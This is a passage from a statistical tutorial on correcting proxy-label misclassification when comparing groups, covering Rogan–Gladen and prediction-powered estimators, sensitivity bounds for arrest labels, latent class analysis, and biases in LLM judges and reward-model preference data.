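where n is the number of cases with the proxy label, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly positive and truly negative cases with gold labels. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test found 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with almost no HIV or with more than the raw figure. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

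The difference estimator doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the identity

E[Y\*] = E[Y] + E[Y\* − Y].

The auditor averages the proxy label over the cases that have only the proxy, then adds the average of gold label minus proxy label in the gold sample. In group A the proxy has 70 false alarms and 30 misses per 1,000 cases, so its rate is 4 points too high and the corrected rate is 34 − 4 = 30%. In group B it has 35 false alarms and 90 misses per 1,000, so its rate is 5.5 points too low and the corrected rate is 24.5 + 5.5 = 30%. Since 2023 this method has become popular for evaluating AI systems, under the name prediction-powered inference. The correction again has to be specific to each group, because adding one average correction to both would leave the 9.5-point gap unchanged.

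With two-phase sampling, the estimate for a group of N people becomes

(1/N) Σ [Y_i + (D_i / s_i)(Y\*_i − Y_i)],

where D_i is 1 if person i has a gold label and 0 otherwise, and s_i is that person's chance of selection.

### Which correction to use

The two estimators use the gold labels differently. Rogan–Gladen uses them only to learn the label's error rates. It ignores how many of the gold cases were positive, although in a random sample that is direct evidence about the prevalence. The difference estimator does use this evidence, but it gives the proxy full weight even when the proxy is poor. A tuned version, called PPI++, solves this by multiplying the proxy's contribution by a number λ:

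π̂ = (average Y\* in the gold sample) + λ·(average Y elsewhere − average Y in the gold sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 uses the gold labels alone. The best value for a yes-or-no label is

λ = [n / (n + m)] · π(1 − π)·J ÷ [p(1 − p)],

where m is the number of gold labels and n now counts only the other cases. Since λ is proportional to J, the estimator gradually stops using the proxy as the proxy becomes less informative.

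The following table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for a group with a true prevalence of 30%, 207 randomly chosen gold labels and a very large number of proxy labels. The last column describes a weak label, with J = 0.2.

| Estimator | Group A | Group B | Sensitivity and specificity both 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.0 |
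| Difference | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Tuned difference | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

In group B, Rogan–Gladen is slightly worse than ignoring the proxy, and with the weak label it is useless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the last three rows holds generally for large random samples. It also proves that when both labels are yes-or-no, no well-behaved estimator based on the same data can beat the optimally tuned one.

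They tested the estimators on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, using language models as the proxy and a tenth of the human votes as gold labels. The 90% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with the difference estimator and 0.27 to 0.30 with tuning. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula for a proportion. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the proxies were too weak to narrow the intervals, and tuning mainly limited how much they widened them.

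Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, because it remains correct if the prevalence differs between the gold sample and the cases of interest. Suppose illness later rises to 50% in both groups while the label's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The label now flags 50% of A and 37.5% of B. An auditor who corrects these rates with the old differences gets 46% for A and 43% for B, and wrongly concludes that A is sicker. Rogan–Gladen gives 50% for both.

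This advantage depends on the error rates staying the same when the prevalence changes, which is doubtful if the new cases are milder and harder to spot. The difference estimator needs no assumption about the errors, provided the gold sample was drawn from the cases of interest at random or with known selection probabilities. Lee and colleagues also show that, with many gold labels, Rogan–Gladen improves on the gold labels alone only if the proxy is accurate. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

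An auditor with a fresh random sample from each group should therefore use the tuned difference estimator. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the gold labels come from a population with a different prevalence and there is reason to think the error rates there also apply to the group being audited. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives an equivalent condition for medical records: the outside patients must be exchangeable with those under study.

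When gold labels are very scarce, a small bias may be worth accepting to reduce variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate prevalence and error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range computed from the gold labels. On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also divided the cases by the proxy's confidence. These gains are for estimating a single overall rate. The method is less attractive for comparing groups, because a bias that differs between groups could create a gap between their estimated rates.

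### Spending the labelling budget

For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten gold cases of each true class and then choosing the mix that gives the shortest interval. With fairly accurate labels, the best ratio of true negatives to true positives is about

(1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)].

In group B, this ratio is (1/0.245 − 1)·√(0.05/0.30), or about 1.3 negatives per positive. But raters have to label a case before anyone knows its class, so the rule works best with a pool of existing gold labels.

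If the aim is to compare two groups, gold cases should be chosen to make the comparison itself precise, rather than the estimate for each group. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) does this by minimising the variance of the comparison, such as an odds ratio. In the worked example, the true odds ratio is 1, but the label gives 1.59. The paper's formula gives a case more weight if the proxy is likely to be wrong about it, if its group is small, or if the outcome in its group is very rare or very common. When the groups have the same prevalence and the proxy is equally accurate in both, the formula implies the same number of gold labels for each group, however unequal their sizes. In a test on chest X-rays that compared the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40, the method was as accurate as a random sample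 with nearly three times as many gold labels.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software with simpler options, such as taking more gold labels from strata where the proxy label varies more. When several proxies are available at different prices, the method in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a fixed budget among them and the gold label. With a larger budget, it moves from the cheap proxies to more accurate ones.

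Rare outcomes need a different plan. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the label wrongly flags 0.1% of posts that follow the rules, about half of the flagged posts are false positives. If the label wrongly flags 0.2% in a second group with the same true share, the measured prevalence is about 0.2% in the first group and 0.3% in the second. Detecting the difference between the two false-positive rates would take about 23,500 randomly chosen rule-following posts per group.

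Pinterest samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then reweights them. At the same budget, this put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as sampling by views alone. A language model labels the sample, and human reviewers check a random part of it. Dobi and colleagues warn that a validation set collected in a more convenient way would misstate the error rates if high-risk posts are harder to judge.

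### Labels on a continuous scale

When the label is an amount or a score, the auditor can regress it on the gold value, the group and their interaction:

E[Y | Y\*, G] = β₀ + β₁Y\* + β₂G + β₃(Y\* × G).

If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the average label is the same in both groups at any given level of need. In the equal-need version of the first section's cost ledger, spending per unit of need is $2,000 in group A and $1,500 in group B. With G = 1 for group B, β₁ is 2,000, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −500, so the shortfall in group B is $500 for someone with one unit of need and $2,000 for someone with four. The auditor should test β₂ and β₃ together and report the gap at several levels of need, because β₂ alone is the gap only for people with no need. The spread of the label around the regression line may also differ between groups, which matters if a decision depends on a cut-off.

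The label has to be the dependent variable, because regressing the gold value on the label would test predictive invariance (see the previous section) instead. If the auditor chose the gold cases by their label value, the regression must also use the sampling weights.

As in the hospital audit, random error in the gold value can produce a false difference between groups. Suppose group B has one more unit of need than group A on average, each unit costs $2,000 in both groups, and 80% of the gold value's variance within each group reflects real differences in need. Among people with the same gold value, those in B will actually have 0.2 units more need on average, so they will cost $400 more on average. Measuring some people twice shows how much random error there is.

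A graded gold value is useful even when the label is yes-or-no. With it, a logistic version of the regression can compare people at the same severity and show whether unequal sensitivities are due only to borderline cases.

The difference estimator for a group's average works unchanged on continuous labels if the proxy is in the same units as the gold value. If the relationship between the proxy and the gold value is curved, the auditor can first fit a flexible curve that predicts the gold value from the proxy. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' simulations, this gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line. Rogan–Gladen has no direct counterpart for continuous labels unless the auditor makes further assumptions about how the label depends on the construct.

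### How the check can go wrong

**Checking only flagged cases.** Reviewing the cases a system has flagged takes little work, and organisations often do it already, but it doesn't show which cases the system missed. In the worked example, 79% of flagged people in group A are ill (270 of 340), compared with 86% in group B (210 of 245), so the label looks better in B even though it misses three times as many ill people there. Reviewing only the cases where two sources disagree has a similar flaw. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert produced the reference labels by reviewing a subset focused on disagreements between the model and the human annotators, which would tend to leave out mistakes both made.

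**Gold labels that share the proxy's bias.** Suppose physicians judge group B from the same incomplete records that the proxy is based on, and overlook 60 of the 90 ill people per 1,000 whom the proxy missed. The gold labels then identify 240 people as ill, including the 210 the proxy identified. The proxy's sensitivity appears to be 87.5%, close to the 90% in group A, and the corrected prevalence in B is 24% instead of 30%. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in these wrong estimates. If the gold label's errors are unrelated to the proxy's, they tend to make the proxy look worse than it is, which is less dangerous in an audit.

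The dementia study's gold label came from a statistical model of survey answers, which researchers had calibrated on 856 people with formal assessments, few of whom were Hispanic. The model used different cut-offs by race and ethnicity to perform similarly across groups. Gianattasio and colleagues found more false positives among Hispanic people in the claims data, but suggest caution about this result. A useful check on a gold label is to measure some cases in each group more accurately, for example with a full clinical examination. If no measurement is good enough to serve as a gold label, the auditor can only set bounds, as the next section describes.

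*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a language model's disagreement with human raters depended on the rater's demographic group. The disagreement rate didn't differ significantly between groups on two of its three datasets. On the third, under one way of prompting the model, it was 38% for Black raters and 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups. The analysis left out groups with fewer than 30 ratings, so it doesn't show how well the label works for them. Leaving them out is reasonable, because 30 cases at a prevalence of 30% include only nine positives, and a sensitivity of 0.70 estimated from nine positives has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

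*Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* recommends combining the validation samples if the error rates look similar across strata. This is risky in a small sample. With 20 true positives per group, the test would miss the difference between 0.90 and 0.70 about two times in three. An auditor who then used the average rates would widen the false gap to 13.1 points. It is safer to report a separate estimate and interval for each group, even if the intervals are wide.

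The error rates describe the label at the time of the check and can drift afterward. If sensitivity in group B later falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the label flags 21.5% of the group, and the old correction gives 25.4%. A gap of 4.6 points appears even though no one's health has changed. Billing rules, diagnostic habits and annotators' instructions all change over time, and a language model used as an annotator can change overnight when its provider updates it.

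Pinterest keeps the model version fixed where it can, sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and periodically repeats the test on fresh gold labels. When the measured prevalence jumps, staff relabel the same posts and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change as real. A daily check of the overall error rate could still miss a change that affects only a small group, so an auditor comparing two groups needs to keep collecting gold labels in both. This also applies when the groups are AI models under evaluation, since a judge may have a different pair of error rates for each model, including new ones.

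## Setting bounds when no trusted label exists

No gold label exists for crime because the police never learn of many offences, so an auditor cannot estimate how often the proxy label is wrong in each group. The auditor can still work out how much the error rates would have to differ between groups to overturn a conclusion, then look for evidence on whether a difference that large is plausible. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a label.

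### The break-even ratio

Suppose a label is positive for 20% of group A and 30% of group B, and never raises a false alarm. The true rate in each group is then the recorded rate divided by the label's sensitivity, π = p ÷ Se. The two true rates are equal when

0.20 ÷ Se_A = 0.30 ÷ Se_B, or Se_B ÷ Se_A = 1.5.

So group B really has the higher rate unless the label records B's positives at least 1.5 times as often as A's.

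| Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Ratio | True rate in A | True rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 44% | 33% |

The comparison between the groups depends only on the ratio of B's sensitivity to A's, and evidence about this ratio is often easier to find than evidence about either sensitivity. The recorded rates alone barely narrow the ratio. No true rate can exceed 100%, so the sensitivity must be at least 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B, which allows any ratio from 0.3 to 5.

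With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the recorded ratio of 1.5 runs from about 1.2 to 1.9. Because of this sampling error, the difference would become statistically insignificant if the label recorded B's positives only 1.2 times as often as A's.

False positives also affect the estimate of the true rate. If the sensitivity is 0.60 in both groups but the label wrongly flags 15% of the true negatives in B and none in A, the true rate is again 33% in each. Researchers who use medical databases often assume equal error rates across the groups they compare, and *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* advises them to justify that assumption.

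### Is such a ratio plausible for arrests?

Suppose the label is arrest, group A is white and group B is Black. For drug offences, a ratio above 1.5 is easy to believe. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, even though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

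The evidence on violent crime is different. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents in police records from 16 US states. After controlling for state, it found that arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders, while arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. Most of that difference arose because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests per crime. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less.

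Police records leave out crimes that nobody reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) allows for these by using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. The survey is used to estimate the chance that the police learn of an offence, given its type, the injuries, any weapon, and the people involved. Each police record is then weighted by one divided by that chance. For example, if the police learn of 40% of assaults of a certain kind, each recorded assault of that kind counts as 2.5.

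By this estimate, about half of violent offences become known to the police and a fifth lead to an arrest. The police learned of crimes by Black offenders slightly more often, but those crimes led to arrest less often. The differences tended to be small once the researchers accounted for the characteristics of the crimes.

For violent crime, then, the ratio seems to be close to 1 or somewhat below. At a ratio of 0.9, the true rates in the example would differ by a factor of 1.67, more than the recorded 1.5, so an auditor should not assume that arrests exaggerate Black offending. But many labels mix the two kinds of crime. COMPAS counts arrests for misdemeanors as well as felonies, so the relevant ratio depends on the mix.

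These estimates are also per offence, whereas a recidivism label is per person. If each offence carries a 20% chance of arrest in one group and 30% in the other, the ratio of arrest rates is 1.5 among people who offend once. Among people who offend five times, 67% and 83% are arrested at least once, so the ratio falls to 1.24. A group whose offenders commit more crimes each will also have a more sensitive label, even if every offence carries the same chance of arrest.

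### Bounds on a model's error rates

An auditor may also want to know whether a model trained on the label has equal error rates across groups. That depends on how many positives the label missed and which ones.

Suppose the police rearrested 200 of 1,000 people from one group, and a model had flagged 150 of those 200 as high risk. The model also flagged 150 of the other 800. Suppose too that up to 50 of those 800 committed new offences without being caught. If 50 did and the model flagged all of them, it missed 50 of 250 reoffenders, or 20%. If it flagged none of them, it missed 100 of 250, or 40%.

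| | Using recorded arrests | Bounds with up to 50 hidden reoffenders | Same, if the model flags hidden and recorded reoffenders equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders the model misses | 25% | 20% to 40% | 25% |
| Non-reoffenders it flags | 18.8% | 13.3% to 20% | 15% to 18.8% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 50% | 50% to 67% | 50% to 62.5% |

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* derives bounds like those in the middle column and applies them to two real risk scores. COMPAS ranks a randomly chosen white defendant who was rearrested above one who wasn't about 69% of the time. If 5% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, the figure for actual reoffending could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. At 12%, which would make the white reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black rate, it could be anywhere from 51% to 84%.

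The other score, built on Pennsylvania sentencing data, appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The evidence of miscalibration would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without it being recorded, provided they were suitably spread across the scores. For that to happen, Black reoffenders would need to be only about 1.07 times as likely as white ones to appear in court records, so the apparent bias is weak evidence about actual offending.

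Deriving such formulas by hand for every new assumption is laborious. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates the work with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its graph for proxy labels has five variables: the group G, the features X, the construct Y\*, the proxy label Y and the model's yes-or-no prediction. G affects X, and both G and X affect Y\* and the prediction. Y\* affects Y, and an arrow from G to Y represents label bias. An optional arrow from X to Y lets the label's errors also depend on the features.

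The auditor sees only G, Y and the prediction, and chooses a cap δ on the share of labels that are wrong, P(Y ≠ Y\*). The software searches all causal models that fit the graph, the observed frequencies and the cap, and reports the smallest and largest values of the chosen fairness measure. This is feasible because all three observed variables have only a few categories. Each variable can depend on its causes in only a finite number of ways, so a causal model reduces to a list of probabilities. The solver gradually narrows the range, and its bounds are valid even if it stops early. Repeating the search with larger caps shows the cap at which the measure stops being informative.

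The table's last column shows the result of removing the arrow from X to Y. Without that arrow, the model flags hidden and recorded reoffenders at the same rate within each group, so the share it misses is known exactly. But assuming the arrow is absent would be wrong if people in heavily policed neighbourhoods had higher scores and were also easier to catch. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

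They judged that nine of the 12 benchmark datasets in their appendix that involve a real decision have proxy labels. For the main experiment, they trained 18 models on each dataset to satisfy various fairness criteria, then computed how badly each criterion might actually be violated. Even small amounts of error made most of the criteria uninformative. For a model trained on US census data to have equal error rates for both groups, 5% wrong labels combined with 5% of the population missing from the data allowed the largest violation mathematically possible.

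Criteria based on how often flagged people turn out positive were the most fragile. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, was the most robust. Because it doesn't use labels, label errors cannot affect it, but it also doesn't show whether the model flagged the right people.

Part of the fragility comes from capping the error rate for the whole population. Suppose two groups of 1,000 both have the figures in the example, so the model appears to treat them equally. A 5% cap allows 100 wrong labels, all of which could be in one group. The model would then miss 50% of that group's reoffenders and 25% of the other's. The same cap would let half the labels be wrong in a group that made up a tenth of the population. An auditor who knows something about each group should set separate caps, or limit the ratio between the groups' sensitivities.

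The cap can also apply to risk estimates instead of labels. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, which examines police frisks, limits the average error in the estimated risk that a person is carrying a weapon.

### When decisions change the label

The decision that a model informs often changes what the label records, as when enrolment in a care programme raises a patient's costs. Besides selective labels (outcomes missing after some decisions), Guerdan and colleagues describe three problems in such cases: the decision may change the outcome, past decisions may have favoured some kinds of people, and unrecorded factors may have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

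*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* re-analyses the synthetic hospital data, dividing both costs and chronic conditions into high and low and treating conditions as the construct. High cost had a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.63 among unenrolled patients, compared with 0.87 and 0.36 among the 452 enrolled. Youden's J is almost the same in both groups, at 0.24 and 0.23. Enrolment seems to go with higher costs for everyone, without making cost a better guide to illness. Enrolment wasn't random, though, so the enrolled patients may have differed in other ways.

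A difference like this can create label bias between groups. Suppose the programme enrols a tenth of the ill people in group A and half of those in group B. With the sensitivities above, the label would identify 64% of ill people in A and 74% in B, even though it works equally well for enrolled patients in both groups.

To handle these problems together, the researchers give each person two possible outcomes and two possible labels, one for each decision t. If q_t(X) is the chance that a person with features X would be ill under decision t, then

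P(Y_t = 1 | X) = Se_t · q_t(X) + (1 − Sp_t) · (1 − q_t(X)).

This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to individuals and with separate error rates for each decision. To estimate q_t, the method trains a model on the people who received decision t, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. It also adjusts the labels for their error rates. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, a recorded positive counts as 1.5 positive examples minus half a negative one. On average, these adjustments give the result that correct labels would.

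The paper proposes several assumptions for estimating the error rates, and any suitable pair is enough. One is that some people have no risk at all, so the lowest predicted rate of positive labels equals the false-alarm rate. Another is that some people are certain to be ill, so the highest predicted rate equals the sensitivity. A third takes the overall prevalence from other research.

The assumption that the highest-risk people are certain to be ill failed on data from a randomised health insurance experiment in Oregon, where their chance of the outcome was only about 81% to 85%. The assumption would be especially misleading when comparing groups. If the label catches 80% of positives in both groups, but the highest true risk is 95% in group A and 75% in group B, the method will estimate sensitivities of 76% and 60%. This gap would look like label bias, even though the groups differ only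 in risk.

In simulations, the full method was 73% to 75% accurate when the researchers supplied the true error rates, close to the 77% achieved by a model trained on the true outcomes. When the method estimated the error rates itself, its accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. In two of the five settings, it was then less accurate than a method that accounted for the decision but ignored label error.

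The model also assumes that, for a given decision and true outcome, the label's errors don't depend on a person's features. If group is one of the features, this assumption rules out label bias between groups. The researchers acknowledge that it can be unreasonable, including in the hospital case, and suggest combining their method with one that lets error rates vary by group. An auditor would then need a sensitivity and a specificity for every combination of group and decision.

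### Estimating error rates from several imperfect labels

Latent class analysis is meant to estimate labels' error rates from their pattern of agreement. It treats the construct as an unobserved class, such as ill or healthy, and assumes that the labels' errors are independent within each class. Among ill people, for example, if one label misses the illness, another must not be more likely to miss it too.

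Estimating the prevalence and each label's sensitivity and specificity separately in each group takes at least three yes-or-no labels. Three labels produce eight possible patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. These are enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), provided that every label is informative and better than chance. Two labels supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

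In 1980 the biostatisticians Hui and Walter proposed a way to estimate the error rates of two labels by using two populations with different prevalences. The data give six numbers. If each label has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. If the error rates can differ between populations, there are ten unknowns, and adding populations doesn't help because each one adds three numbers and five unknowns.

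The Hui–Walter design therefore assumes no label bias between the populations. That may be reasonable for a laboratory test used in two towns, but an audit for label bias cannot assume it. Suppose two labels give these results for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Both positive | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 136 | 104 | 104 | 656 |
| Group B | 262 | 118 | 118 | 502 |

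Two quite different accounts fit these counts, apart from rounding.

| | Prevalence, A and B | Sensitivity of both labels, A and B | Specificity of both labels, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 20% and 40% | 80% and 80% | 90% and 90% |
| Equal prevalence | 30% and 30% | 67% and 90% | 94% and 84% |

The Hui–Walter method always returns the first account. The perfect fit is not evidence for that account, because the method estimates as many unknowns as there are independent values in the data.

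Correlated errors can distort Hui–Walter estimates even when the error rates are equal. In the break-even example, suppose a second label comes from the same records as the first and agrees with it in every case. The method will then give estimates of zero error for both labels and true rates of 20% and 30%, whatever the records leave out.

Adding a third label doesn't solve this. Suppose 30% of a group is ill, and two labels miss the same third of the ill people but make no other errors. A third, independent label has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Latent class analysis will estimate a prevalence of 20% and treat the first two labels as perfect. It will count the ill people whom only the third label flags as false positives, and so estimate that label's specificity at 84%. If another group has the same true prevalence but the first two labels miss no one in it, the analysis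 will also find a difference in prevalence that doesn't exist.

Labels from language models are likely to have this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. For estimating an average error rate, they provided about as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges.

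Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. Hossain and colleagues didn't fit latent class models, but one that assumed independence would tend to overestimate the accuracy of judges that share errors like this.

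Four labels give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to estimate correlations between particular labels. The analyst still has to decide which correlations to allow, and a blind spot shared by all four labels can go undetected. Where possible, it is a better use of effort to collect a small set of gold labels, which Hossain and colleagues recommend for finding shared errors. Otherwise, the analyst can vary the assumed correlation and report how large it would have to be to change the comparison between groups.

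## Testing preference labels and reward models

Reward models learn from raters' clicks on the better of two answers. A click is harder to check than a diagnosis because developers often don't specify what it should measure. It could measure the answer's quality against a standard such as factual accuracy. It could also measure the rater's considered preference, which is the choice they would make with enough time and information, or which answer would benefit the user more.

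As with health costs, whether the clicks are biased depends on the construct. Suppose doctors and patients compare pairs of equally accurate medical answers, one short and one long. Doctors choose the short answer 70% of the time, and patients choose it 30% of the time. If the construct is considered preference, and both groups would make the same choices after reflection, the labels are sound and the groups want different things. If the construct is accuracy, every pair is a tie, so the clicks are biased toward short answers among doctors and toward long answers among patients. If the construct is users' benefit, we can't tell from the clicks alone, and somebody has to find out whether patients who read the short answers manage their treatment better.

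### A preference model with group terms

The reward model in the first section assumes that only the difference in reward between two answers affects the click. An auditor can add a second influence:

P(A over B) = σ(a_g(q_A − q_B) + c_g(z_A − z_B)).

Here g is the group, q is the quality of an answer (or whichever construct the auditor has chosen), and z is a feature that shouldn't count in itself, such as length or dialect. The coefficient a_g measures how strongly the clicks depend on quality in group g, and c_g measures how strongly they depend on the feature. The labels are biased between groups if either coefficient differs across them.

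Suppose A is better by 0.5 units of quality, but B is one unit longer. The table shows how often A wins.

| | Length has no effect (c = 0) | Length attracts clicks (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks follow quality (a = 1) | 62% | 43% |
| Clicks barely follow quality (a = 0.2) | 52% | 33% |

A low value of a makes the clicks noisier, but A still wins more than half the time, so enough clicks will identify the better answer. With c at 0.8, the worse answer wins, and more clicks increase confidence in the wrong result.

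Even when c is the same for all raters, it can disadvantage some types of content. If every rater favours long answers, and answers in one language tend to be shorter, the clicks will understate the quality of answers in that language.

Clicks alone cannot reveal c, because nobody observes q. Define a new quality scale q′ = q + kz, which gives credit for length. Then

a(q_A − q_B) + c(z_A − z_B) = a(q′_A − q′_B) + (c − ak)(z_A − z_B).

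Both sides predict the same clicks. With a = 1 and k = 0.8, a rater who seemed to favour length (c = 0.8) now appears to judge only quality (c = 0), on a scale where longer answers really are better. Comparing two groups of raters helps only partly. If a is 1 in both groups and c is 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the new scale changes the values of c to −0.8 and 0. The difference between the groups is still 0.8, but now the first group looks biased instead of the second. Test-item analysts have the same problem when they can see that two items differ but not which one is faulty.

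The auditor therefore needs anchors, pairs of answers whose difference in quality is known without asking the raters. Math problems, programs that can be run against tests, and factual questions can supply these. If both answers are correct and equally clear but one is a unit longer, raters with c = 0.8 will choose the longer one 69% of the time, since σ(0.8) = 0.69. Pairs of equal length with one right and one wrong answer show how closely the raters' choices follow quality.

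However, anchors from easy tasks may mislead. A rater who can check a sum has little reason to be swayed by length, but may rely on it when comparing two pieces of legal advice. Good anchors are pairs that the developer can check but the rater can't easily check.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, fitted a model of this kind without anchors. They used 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers, to estimate how several features affected an answer's chance of winning. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources cited raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The model allows for some language models writing better answers than others, but its estimates can't show whether a particular answer with varied sources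 won because raters liked the variety or because the answer was better.

Hou and colleagues estimated the same effects for four language models judging the same pairs. The variety of sources had a larger effect on these judges, between 5.2 and 7.5 points. Comparing two groups of judges on identical pairs partly controls for quality, but a less random judge will show larger effects for nearly every feature. The larger figures may therefore reflect less random choices as well as a greater weight on citations.

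### Groups of raters

Raters who disagree may have conflicting preferences, or they may be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on raters' judgments.) One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. If raters read the word differently, the developer should first ask a clearer question. Training the chatbot to suit different users might be reasonable if raters agree on the meaning and still choose differently.

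Many developers check raters by showing them the same item twice. This catches careless raters, but not those who apply the same unintended meaning every time. In the preference model, a rater with a = 1 and c = 0 chooses A, the better answer in the table above, 62% of the time, and would make the same choice twice only 53% of the time. A rater with a = 10 and c = 8 gives length the same weight relative to quality as the biased rater in the table, but is far less random. This rater chooses the worse answer 95% of the time and makes the same choice twice 91% of the time. A filter based on consistency would therefore remove the unbiased rater and keep the biased one.

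Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently individuals rated very similar items in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts are. The same person's ratings of two such items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

The second figure exaggerates the problem. The PluriHarms ratings came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap was expected. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Even so, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

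PRISM also included 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion. For example, one person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a celebrity's merits as a role model was balanced or evasive.

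In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters was also more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. For 18.6% of the prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out.

That result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. A person who rates nearly every prompt at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in consistency. This is mildly reassuring about the reliability of different groups, but two groups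 can be equally consistent and still mean different things by "harmful".

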